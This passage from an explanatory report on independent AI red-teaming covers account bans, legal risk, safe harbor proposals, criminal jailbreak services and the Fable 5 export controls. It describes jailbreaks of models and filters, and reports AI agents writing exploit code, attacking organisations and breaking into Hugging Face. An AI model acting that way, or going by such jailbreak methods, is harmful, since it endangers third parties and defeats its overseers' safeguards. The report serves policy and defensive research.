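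Even an accurate filter will flag many innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose that one in 200 people who use a coding agent for reverse engineering is an attacker, and that the filter catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Among 20,000 users, it would flag 95 attackers and 398 innocent people. If the company closed every flagged account, about four in five of the banned users would be innocent.

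Anthropic often uses a milder measure than closing accounts. Cornelißen's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026) explains that if a filter flags a cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5.5 or one of the Fable models, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the session stays on that model until the user switches back. A wrongly flagged customer can therefore keep working, but a tester who overlooks the switch will record the older model's answers under the newer one's name. Anthropic also closes accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) mentions a Reddit user who claimed that the company suspended their account over a reverse-engineering project and later restored it.

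The outcome of an appeal is hard to predict. One OpenAI user reported receiving a form rejection in under an hour, while another said that OpenAI restored their account about 20 minutes after repeated appeals. Nobody has verified either story. Being well known may help. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, creator of the agent platform OpenClaw, and restored his account within hours of his public complaint, according to Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*. He wasn't testing the model's safety, and Anthropic didn't explain its decision. A Gemini restriction sometimes also affects the user's whole Google account.

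These cases show that testers have been banned, but not how often. OpenAI hasn't published figures for closures like log4j's, and people who keep their accounts rarely post about it.

### Computer-misuse law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. It also lets victims sue, usually only if they have lost at least $5,000. It is unsettled whether jailbreaking a chatbot can violate the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. This favours testers, because customers are allowed to send messages to a chatbot. A developer could argue that safeguards put part of the system off limits and that a jailbreak bypasses them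 to reach it. The court didn't decide whether a contract alone can put something off limits.

Criminal charges for good-faith testing are unlikely. In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, or merely for breaking a website's terms of service. But the research part of the policy concerns security flaws, so it clearly applies to a harmless test that gets an AI agent to leak data, and less clearly to a test that shows a chatbot is biased. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing.

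In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer credentials to enter its AI service and of selling tools that evaded the safeguards. The lawsuit, which relied on both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and copyright law, is the closest to a case against volunteer testers, though the group wasn't testing anything. A company would have a much weaker case against a tester who used their own account and reported the result.

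Companies have nevertheless made aggressive legal arguments against unwelcome research. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI responded in February 2024 by accusing the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products, referring to prompts that made ChatGPT reproduce articles. OpenAI made the accusation in its defence and did not sue over it. The social network X sued a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, over research into hate speech on the site, but a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024. An unpaid tester might not be able to afford even a successful defence.

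The legal risk increases after a company tells someone to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled against a firm that kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A banned tester who opens a second account would therefore be in a weaker legal position than before the ban. The law is much clearer if a test reaches someone else's computers, for example when an agent under attack breaks into a real company's website.

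### Copyright law and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. An AI system contains copyrighted software, so a developer might argue that the system's safeguards are such a measure. Courts can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. That would exclude most hobbyists, but a tester seeking a bounty could be less certain of being excluded.

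Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from Section 1201 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption, and supporters of AI research asked for another to protect people who study bias and other harmful output in generative AI. The Librarian refused the request in October 2024, following the Office's recommendation.

The Copyright Office accepted that the research mattered but concluded that Section 1201 wasn't what was impeding it. The researchers complained mainly about account bans and restrictive terms, which result from companies' control over their own services, so an exemption from copyright law wouldn't have restored anyone's account. The Office's refusal to grant one left testers without explicit protection, though it is somewhat reassuring that the Office didn't see Section 1201 as the main threat to them. The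 closest example of enforcement is Microsoft's use of the law against alleged credential thieves, so the risk to someone who types prompts into their own account is probably low.

The current exemptions last until October 2027. If the next review follows the last one's timetable, petitions would have been due in summer 2026, and written arguments would start around the end of that year. A new petition would need better evidence that Section 1201 itself deters research, such as a developer's letter threatening to sue under it. Testers who have received such letters could help by publishing them.

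### Output that is illegal to create or hold

Well-meaning testers have much less protection when the output itself is illegal. US federal law bans possession of images of child sexual abuse, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and has no general exception for research. A volunteer who tests whether an image generator will produce such material may therefore commit a crime if it does. A narrow defence covers people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. It may help someone who comes across an image by accident, but it is a poor basis for a planned experiment.

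Testing that involves child sexual abuse material is more likely to be detected than other kinds of testing. OpenAI says it reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and US law requires online services to report such material when they become aware of it. The report may reach investigators before anyone asks whether the user was a researcher. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared gives people who find flaws any guidance on this material.

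In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with producing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of children and sending some to a teenager. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of private possession on constitutional grounds but let the others proceed, and the government appealed the dismissal. Anderegg was not a tester, so his case doesn't show how a court would treat one. But even if prosecution of a well-meaning tester is unlikely, the penalties are severe enough that volunteers shouldn't test whether a model will produce such images.

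### The UK and the EU

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 criminalises unauthorised access to computers and was written without a public-interest defence for researchers. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one. British law also makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Having a reasonable excuse, which can include academic research or journalism, is a defence. A hobbyist who gets a chatbot to write bomb-making instructions may find it harder to use this defence, and would be safer not keeping or sharing the answer.

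In November 2025, the UK government went further than most countries by proposing to let authorised testers, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, check whether models can produce child abuse images. This would allow the necessary tests without creating a general exception that offenders could exploit. Volunteers would still have to leave the testing to authorised organisations.

EU countries have their own computer-crime laws under a common directive from 2013. The directive's preamble says that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability, which is clearer than US law. EU law also protects some study and decompilation of lawfully acquired software, whatever the contract says, so OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* ban reverse engineering only where the law allows such a ban. These laws do not oblige a company to keep a tester's account open.

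### The safe harbor proposal

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and more than 20 co-authors proposed that AI companies protect independent researchers with a two-part safe harbor. Hundreds of people later signed an open letter supporting it. The proposal covered research into security flaws and any other unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids users to elicit, so it would protect people testing for bias as well as those looking for data leaks.

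The legal half is a company's promise not to sue over good-faith research. Researchers would have to follow the company's published disclosure policy, for instance by reporting what they found and avoiding harm to other users. Software companies have made similar promises for years. A company can forgive breaches of its own terms and declare that it authorised the testing, which would remove most of the basis for a CFAA claim. But it can't make child abuse images legal or prevent another company from suing over tests of that other company's system.

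The technical half of the proposal protects researchers' access to their accounts. Legal protection alone would have done little for log4j, whom OpenAI didn't sue. Longpre's group proposed that companies let independent bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers should have protected accounts. Alternatively, companies could commit to a transparent appeal process in which they explain suspensions and restore access to people who were doing legitimate research. The safeguards would stay on, so protected researchers would see the same refusals as everyone else but wouldn't lose their accounts for trying to get past them.

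The companies have only partly adopted the legal half of the proposal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". That promise is hard to reconcile with its current ban on unsolicited safety testing, and a cautious researcher would ask the company which takes priority. Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 covers one kind of flaw, and Google's exception depends on its own testing programmes.

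HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive any of its terms that conflict with this. It also promises to support researchers if someone else takes action against them over authorised work. The standard is useful because it covers harmful or biased behaviour as well as conventional security flaws, and because companies don't have to draft their own. But it applies only to organisations that adopt it and to systems they control, so testers still have to check whether it covers a particular product.

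No large developer appears to have adopted the technical half in full. OpenAI allows appeals and grants case-by-case exceptions to "specific partners", but it decides both itself.

### Whether criminals would pose as researchers

Developers object that malicious users would exploit a safe harbor by claiming to be researchers. This is a real problem because a jailbreak looks the same whoever sends it. If a company had to accept every claim of good faith, it could not ban an attacker who kept asking for malware.

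Registration would allow a company to check the claim before testing begins. Researchers would give their names, describe their work and use a designated account, which would make misuse easier to investigate. Developers already run similar schemes for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber reduces refusals for verified defenders, and its Daybreak programme gives approved organisations a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. CafeF reports that in OpenAI's own tests, this model completed 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could presumably also vet people who only want to test the ordinary product without losing their accounts, since that product is much less dangerous.

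These schemes are for defenders who want help from the model, though, and don't necessarily cover people who want to show that its safeguards fail. Registration also excludes many testers. Pliny the Liberator works under a pseudonym, and a user who finds a failure by accident can't register in advance.

A developer that vets researchers itself may favour those who are unlikely to embarrass it. Independent vetting by a university or public body could apply the same criteria to the company's critics and supporters. This would require money and staff, and universities might find it easiest to approve their own academics. To include the cannabis farm worker whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, a vetting body would have to judge past reports and references as well as job titles.

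Appeals after suspension suit pseudonymous and accidental testers best. The company can still suspend a suspicious account immediately, then restore it if the logs and the tester's explanation support a claim of good faith. Some criminals would lie in their appeals, but they would stay suspended while they waited, and they would struggle to justify a record of attempts to sell malware. Appeals would also correct mistakes unrelated to research, including many of the 398 wrongful bans in the example above. For appeals to work, the company would have to tell users what it had flagged, because an honest tester can say little in response to an email that gives only "Cyber Abuse" as the reason.

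## Harms to the public and to the testers

Developers justify account bans and confidentiality agreements partly by the damage a jailbreak could do if it spread. Security companies have documented a market in unrestricted AI, but nobody appears to have published a case tracing a volunteer's jailbreak from a forum post to a victim. Testing can also harm the testers and people who never agreed to take part.

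### From a public post to a paying criminal

A volunteer's jailbreak helps a criminal only if the criminal finds it, uses it before the developer blocks it, and gets something from it that other tools wouldn't have provided as easily.

The most direct evidence that criminals copy public jailbreaks comes from a 2023 study of criminal forums by the security company Sophos. Cyber Security News reports that people had already publicly shared the jailbreaks found on those forums, and that there was little evidence of members developing new ones. Volunteers' work apparently saved criminals some research. But a criminal with a good private jailbreak has little reason to post it, so criminals may depend on public ones less than the forums suggest.

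Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more forum posts from criminals who want to employ or work with AI specialists, including prompt engineers. This may be because public jailbreaks no longer last long enough to be useful, though Sophos also notes that criminals commonly pay for expertise they lack.

A leaked system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model, is less directly useful to an attacker. Pliny the Liberator published what he said was the system prompt of Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, it covered the model's personality, its safety classifiers, and how it decides what to refuse. An attacker could learn from this which defences to expect, but couldn't get past them with the text alone. Customers could also learn what the company has instructed the model to do, which is a fair reason to want the prompt public.

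Criminals can buy access to jailbroken models instead of learning to jailbreak them. Malwarebytes' *Jailbroken AIs are helping cybercriminals to hone their craft* (2025) describes how attackers got past the safeguards of public chatbots, then sold access on underground forums as "uncensored" models. In February 2025, an account called keanu offered a tool on BreachForums that turned out to run on Grok, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. By the end of that year, Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found the market consolidating around sellers of jailbroken access, though these sellers repeatedly claimed to have their own models.

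Kriminal, a website with a login button and a free tier, is a well-documented example. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the code the site sends to visitors' browsers lists its suppliers. Its main model is Grok, from SpaceXAI. It reaches Mistral and Llama models through an intermediary and also offers Claude, though the code doesn't show how the operators access it. The operators had advertised the service as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but they jailbreak these models and sell the answers as the work of their own AI.

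ThreatDown goes further than its evidence when it concludes that anyone can now rent frontier AI for about the price of a Netflix subscription. The code names Grok 3 models, which date from early 2025. The service identified itself as Grok 4 when the researchers asked, but ThreatDown treats such answers as only suggestive. ThreatDown also reports no test of how well Kriminal handles criminal requests, and it doesn't trace the jailbreak to a public post. It has a commercial interest in the threat because it is the business security arm of Malwarebytes, as SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) points out.

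The number of customers is uncertain, but even a few competent ones can do a lot of damage. Kriminal claims on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both figures are right, the average user has sent about eight messages, which looks more like curiosity than regular criminal work. Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops* cites an estimate by the security company Group-IB that several sellers of self-hosted criminal models had more than 1,000 users between them. Rapid7, another security company, describes many services in this market as short-lived, deceptive or rebranded, but considers the demand real.

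Developers' threat reports offer the best evidence of actual attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had got past Claude's safeguards and used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, breaking into a few. The case shows that defeating safeguards can help serious attackers, but not that volunteers helped them, because Anthropic didn't trace the group's method to a public jailbreak.

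### Services with no safeguards to repair

Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* reports that Sophos spotted an advertisement for a service called Luciferus on the hacking forum Exploit on 24 August 2026. Its sellers present it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for malware that would let an attacker control someone else's computer, it supplied code and an explanation in Russian. This shows that Luciferus accepts such requests, but not whether its code works, because Sophos didn't run it.

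| | Kriminal | Luciferus |
|---|---|---|
| What customers use | Mainly Grok, with other companies' models for some tasks | A model without safeguards, possibly based on Alibaba's Qwen (Sophos has low confidence in this) |
| Monthly price of paid plans | $12.99 to $99 | $22 to $47.14 on its website, but $35 to $75 in the forum advertisement |
| Best evidence | The list of suppliers in the site's own code | One answer to a request for malware |
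| Unverified claims | The number of users | The model's size, originality, performance and privacy |
| Effect of a developer repairing a jailbreak | Could disable the service on that developer's models | None |

Kriminal is also difficult to shut down, in its case because its host, its payment processor and the AI companies each see only their own part of the business. ThreatDown expects that stopping it would take about a dozen complaints to different companies.

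Some sellers of criminal AI services operate openly. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes Xanthorox, an AI built for crime, whose developer has a public YouTube channel and sells access through a Discord server. Other services stay on the darknet, which users reach through anonymising software. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) reports that the security company Resecurity identified one of these, DIG AI, in September 2025 and saw criminals use it more over the following months.

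Unrestricted AI is easy to find without a jailbreak, and someone with a suitable computer can run it without a seller. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose descriptions advertised a lack of guardrails, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. One person or program can download a model many times, so this is not a count of users, and many users want an unfiltered model for fiction or research.

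These alternatives haven't replaced the large companies' products. ReliaQuest, which monitors criminal forums, finds that abusing an existing model is far more realistic for most criminals than building one. It also finds that criminals now discuss purpose-built "dark" models less often.

### Whether to publish or withhold

The main argument for publishing a jailbreak is that public embarrassment makes companies fix it. Private reports may achieve nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI got only an automated reply. Kriminal's use of Grok makes the lack of any further response look worse, although nothing links Barton-Cooper's jailbreak to the one Kriminal's operators use.

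Publication also lets other researchers learn from a flaw and check whether it affects more models. 0DIN tested a collection of known jailbreaks and found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which it lost access to before it had finished testing. The decline suggests that Anthropic's defences improved. But a bug bounty programme can keep such a collection confidential and still use it to measure progress, so the result supports sharing jailbreaks with competent testers more than posting them on X.

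The same figures are also a reason to withhold jailbreaks from the public. Some jailbreaks kept working on newer models after 0DIN catalogued them, so a criminal who copies a public one may be able to use it for longer than its finder expects. If it works on several companies' models, a fix by one company won't stop its use on the others.

A strong defence can also fail when attackers invent a new method. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that by January 2026, 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences. By the rule of three, the success rate would be below about one in 66,000 attempts, if the attempts were independent. The following month, the UK AISI developed a more powerful kind of attack on closed models. The rule only covers attempts like those already made, so the earlier result provided little information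 about this new kind of attack.

Whether publishing a jailbreak does more harm than good depends partly on how many criminals already have it. Suppose a developer would take 90 days to repair it after a private report but only 10 after a public one, and publication would give it to 1,000 criminals, for a total of 10,000 days of use. If five criminals had already found it, keeping it private would give them 450 days of use, so publishing would be much worse. If 200 had found it, they would get 18,000 days, and publishing would be better. The break-even point is about 111 criminals. A volunteer can't know the real numbers, and the 10-day limit doesn't apply if the jailbreak also works on a model that nobody will repair.

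The harm also depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. After Pliny posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving information about explosives and other sensitive subjects, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the screenshots didn't demonstrate a jailbreak. The company said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. This is the same idea as capability gain and a reasonable standard for severity. But it also weakens the company's case for secrecy, because a developer that considers an answer harmless has little reason to object when someone publishes it.

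Pliny, who had published his GPT-4o jailbreak within hours, said in a statement on 24 July 2026 that he was withholding a jailbreak technique he called universal. No independent test of it appears to be public. His claim is plausible, because *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that let the model develop ways to exploit software flaws by itself. But this doesn't show that Pliny had found one.

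Finders who announce a jailbreak without releasing it give criminals little to copy and still warn developers of a possible problem. They can also take credit for something nobody can check. To have the claim verified, they can demonstrate the jailbreak confidentially to a government institute or another independent tester, then publish the tester's verdict without the method.

The case for withholding jailbreaks has become stronger since July, because they can now unlock more dangerous capabilities. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cybersecurity capability level it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a jailbreak gave the public that ability, the usual argument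 that criminals can get the same help elsewhere would be hard to defend.

Purpose-built criminal services weaken the arguments both for withholding jailbreaks and for publishing them. Withholding a jailbreak doesn't protect anyone from Luciferus, and publishing one doesn't push its sellers to add safeguards, because they want the model to answer everything. Since criminals can already buy Luciferus, a jailbreak that produces simple malware may add little to what they have. But Kriminal's operators still pay for Grok, which suggests that commercial models offer them some advantage, perhaps better answers or just less work to run. Publication is therefore easiest to defend when a jailbreak produces only what unrestricted models already provide, and hardest when it unlocks abilities that few models have.

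### Distress among testers

Some testing requires people to spend hours producing violent, abusive or hateful material. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong described this work in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024. They expected to remember one image of a dead person "for way too long", and said that red teaming takes a deep emotional toll.

Content moderators see similar material, but usually after someone else has made it, while a red teamer has to play the person who wants it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this "interactional labor". The tester acts as a malicious user, imagines the harm they could do, gets the model to produce it, documents the result and starts again. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, a tester may have to learn and use the coded language of white supremacists.

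Pendse and colleagues review earlier research and make recommendations, without collecting new data. The interviews and press accounts they cite describe guilt, nightmares, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, hypervigilance and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Some testers experienced moral injury, the guilt or shame people feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. In one set of interviews, red teamers felt worse about themselves as they got better at the work, because of the tactics it required and the material it produced. A worker in that research described the job as "scarring their brain for money".

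People can feel guilty about manipulating software. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks to a learner who answered questions incorrectly. Participants in the later version knew that the learner was virtual but still showed physical signs of stress. These signs were weaker but still present when the learner communicated only through text, much as a chatbot does.

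That experiment makes the testers' accounts more believable, but short-term stress in a laboratory is not lasting psychological harm. Pendse and colleagues also cite research on soldiers who killed people in war and on slaughterhouse workers. Those comparisons are weaker, because red teamers know their conversations don't injure anyone. The interviews with red teamers are more relevant, though they can't show how common lasting distress is.

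Many testers enjoy the work. Participants in an early Anthropic study reported positive feelings about their tasks, and the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly did it out of curiosity or for fun. How testers feel probably depends largely on the material. Someone who tests responses to suicidal users every evening may have a much harder time than someone who gets a chatbot to rewrite a rap song in the style of Chaucer.

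Automation could make the remaining human work worse. Pendse and colleagues expect that as software takes over routine attacks, people may have to concentrate on the unusual and disturbing material that automated tools handle badly. Testers would then elicit fewer harmful answers but find a larger share of them upsetting.

### The support that testers have

Companies have started to acknowledge the harm to testers. OpenAI's published approach to outside red teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. At DEF CON in 2024, four members of Meta's red team asked the audience to be kind to people who do this work. But access to support depends on how a tester is employed. A full-time employee may have health insurance, a manager and colleagues who understand the job, while many contractors have no health benefits. In one study of content moderation, a moderator without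 adequate insurance had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist.

Offering counselling isn't always enough. Some moderators worried that a counsellor would report what they said to their employer, and others didn't want to traumatise the counsellor. In another study, moderators who talked to colleagues tended to be less distressed, as did those who had mental health services available. Using the services wasn't significantly associated with lower distress, but counselling may still help, because the people who seek it may be the most distressed to begin with. These findings suggest that employers should give testers time to talk to one another as well as access to a counsellor.

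Pendse and colleagues also borrow practices from actors and war photographers. Actors use "de-roling" to separate themselves from their characters after a performance, and debriefing to discuss with others how a role affected them. Photographers learn to monitor their exposure to distressing images, as they would with radiation, and to stop before it does lasting damage. These practices seem sensible and cheap, but the evidence for them comes from other professions, and nobody appears to have tested whether they help red teamers.

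A volunteer at home has no employer to provide any of this. The closest substitute may be a Discord server, where other testers understand the work and are often online late at night. They can listen, but they aren't trained to recognise a crisis, and a tester who posts a disturbing answer there may distress them too.

Volunteers have some protections that employees lack. They can stop at any time and avoid subjects that upset them. They can also talk openly about what they saw, unless they have joined a confidential bounty. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers use a separate alias and chat application to keep the role separate from the rest of their lives. Many jailbreakers already use an alias for privacy. A volunteer can also set a time limit, shrink disturbing images and turn off the sound, as some moderators do.

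Bounties can discourage these habits. A prize for the first success encourages long sessions, and a non-disclosure agreement may leave a tester unsure what she can tell a friend. Pendse and colleagues think such agreements may not cover testers' emotional experiences, but a volunteer without a lawyer can't be certain. Sponsors could state that testers may discuss how the work affected them.

Organisers of public events have more control over what volunteers see. Participants in NIST's ARIA pilot didn't have to read anything horrifying because their tasks were mild, such as getting a television guide to give away plots. If an event needs violent material, its organisers could warn people before they register, let them choose another subject, and have someone available to talk to afterwards. They should also tell volunteers later which safeguards changed because of their work. Moderators felt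 most motivated when they knew they had helped someone, but their employers had no consistent way of telling them.

### Harm to bystanders

A test may involve people who don't know about it. Suppose a volunteer types in a former colleague's name to find out whether an assistant will invent crimes about private individuals. If it does and she posts a screenshot, she may spread the false accusation further than the assistant would have. Search engines may connect it to the colleague for years, and deleting the post won't remove other people's copies.

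The volunteer could use an invented person or, with permission, a friend. Invented names don't work for every test, because a model may treat someone in its training data differently from someone who doesn't exist. For those tests, testers can use their own names, as Latanya Sweeney did on Google. They can then publish the result with the name removed, or keep the accusation private and report only how often the model made one.

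Tests involving personal data need similar care. Kriminal sells dossiers on people for between 55 and 90 cents each, so it is reasonable to test whether mainstream assistants will compile them. But a successful test on a stranger produces a real dossier that includes the person's address. The tester can check the assistant's accuracy just as well with a willing participant, who can also say which details are wrong.

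Testing can also harm companies that have no part in it. During a test run by OpenAI, its agents broke into Hugging Face. A volunteer who gives an agent access to the live internet could cause the same kind of harm on a smaller scale.

Testing can also burden the communities it should protect. Testers draw on their own lives to find failures that others would miss, and one participant at DEF CON in 2023 said attacks based on personal experience gave more interesting results. A survivor of domestic abuse may notice that a chatbot's friendly relationship advice repeats what her abuser used to say. To document this, she may have to describe her past to the chatbot, read its answer and repeat the exchange enough times to establish a pattern. Members of a religious minority who test for hate speech have to ask the chatbot for insults about their own group.

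Leaving these people out would bring back the blind spots of company testing, but organisers can ask less of them. Survivors could help choose the scenarios and decide what counts as a harmful answer, while software or other testers run the conversations. They could then review a few edited examples instead of hundreds of raw ones. Pendse and colleagues suggest presenting red teaming as "bearing witness" to harm on behalf of others, which may give some people a sense of purpose. A sponsor shouldn't use that idea to avoid paying testers. Pendse and colleagues also point out that short contracts help companies recruit a more diverse group of testers but leave many of them without employer-funded mental health care.

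## When governments act on outside findings, and who is accountable

A finding sometimes reaches a government, which can block a product nationwide or order the company to withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models a day after a senior official heard about a jailbreak. Earlier that year, regulators in several countries acted against Grok, the chatbot on X, after users and campaign groups documented how it was altering photographs of women and children.

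### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small number of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it.

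Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance at home. The government then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to a US business. Officials also distrusted how Anthropic kept giving more organisations access to Mythos. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

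According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about another subject, that his researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Amazon had already notified Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. All of this comes from unnamed people, and Amazon doesn't discuss such conversations.

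The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call, the company was told to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, but was given no details.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government permission before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known use of US export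 controls on a particular frontier model.

### Two findings that became one story

Pliny the Liberator had announced his own jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its release, and some coverage conflated his finding with Amazon's. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* attributes the administration's alarm to reports from Amazon and "another cybersecurity researcher". But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names only the Amazon report as the trigger. David Sacks, the administration's best-known defender, referred to a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, which doesn't describe Pliny. There is no good public evidence that Pliny's post contributed to the order.

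The findings also concerned different defences. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had talked the model out of its conversational refusals, but that the separate filters kept working. It added that Fable 5 hadn't written the answers in some of his screenshots, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Outsiders can't verify these claims, because only Anthropic can check its logs. The Amazon researchers, by contrast, got the model to do a kind of work that the filters should have blocked.

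Their report is unpublished, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and now runs a company that advises on handling vulnerabilities. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. By her account, the researchers tested Fable 5 and two other Claude models on software with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers got past the refusal and, after several manual steps, had scripts that tested whether a repair worked. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work that every capable model ought to do.

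Anthropic's account is slightly less reassuring, because the company acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris may be describing the same code, since testing a repair can involve triggering the flaw. Anthropic then gave the task to other models. It reports that several less capable ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added no capability beyond what those other models offer.

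Anthropic ran that comparison itself and also chose the expert who read the report. Dozens of security professionals also argued that other models could reproduce the results, in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. But Moussouris, who signed the letter too, says her colleagues hadn't read the report. Their experience with other models is useful evidence about what those models can do, but much weaker evidence about what Amazon found.

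Amazon's researchers weren't volunteers either. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first organisations with access to Mythos. Its chief executive could reach the treasury secretary within a day, whereas Barton-Cooper's report to xAI got only an automated reply. The government's speed in June is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a report from someone it doesn't know.

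### The administration's case

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, published his account on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that a jailbreak that lets people use such a weapon must be serious.

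A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Another source, familiar with the administration's thinking, said Anthropic initially held that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. Both may be describing the same conversation, because Anthropic could have disputed the need for a repair and still been willing to talk. Neither side has released a record of the calls.

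An official also complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing that someone could jailbreak it. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find jailbreaks, and it says the government explicitly approved the release. Nobody knows how to rule out jailbreaks, so if the possibility of one were enough to block a release, no developer could release a model.

A better argument is that Fable 5 has abilities GPT-5.5 lacks, and if its filters had failed once, a second failure might release them. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because none exceeded the level that Mythos had set. On this view, the fact that GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's report doesn't settle the matter. The risk of a second failure was a good reason to investigate quickly, but it wasn't evidence that anyone had reached those abilities, and Anthropic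 says the technique didn't.

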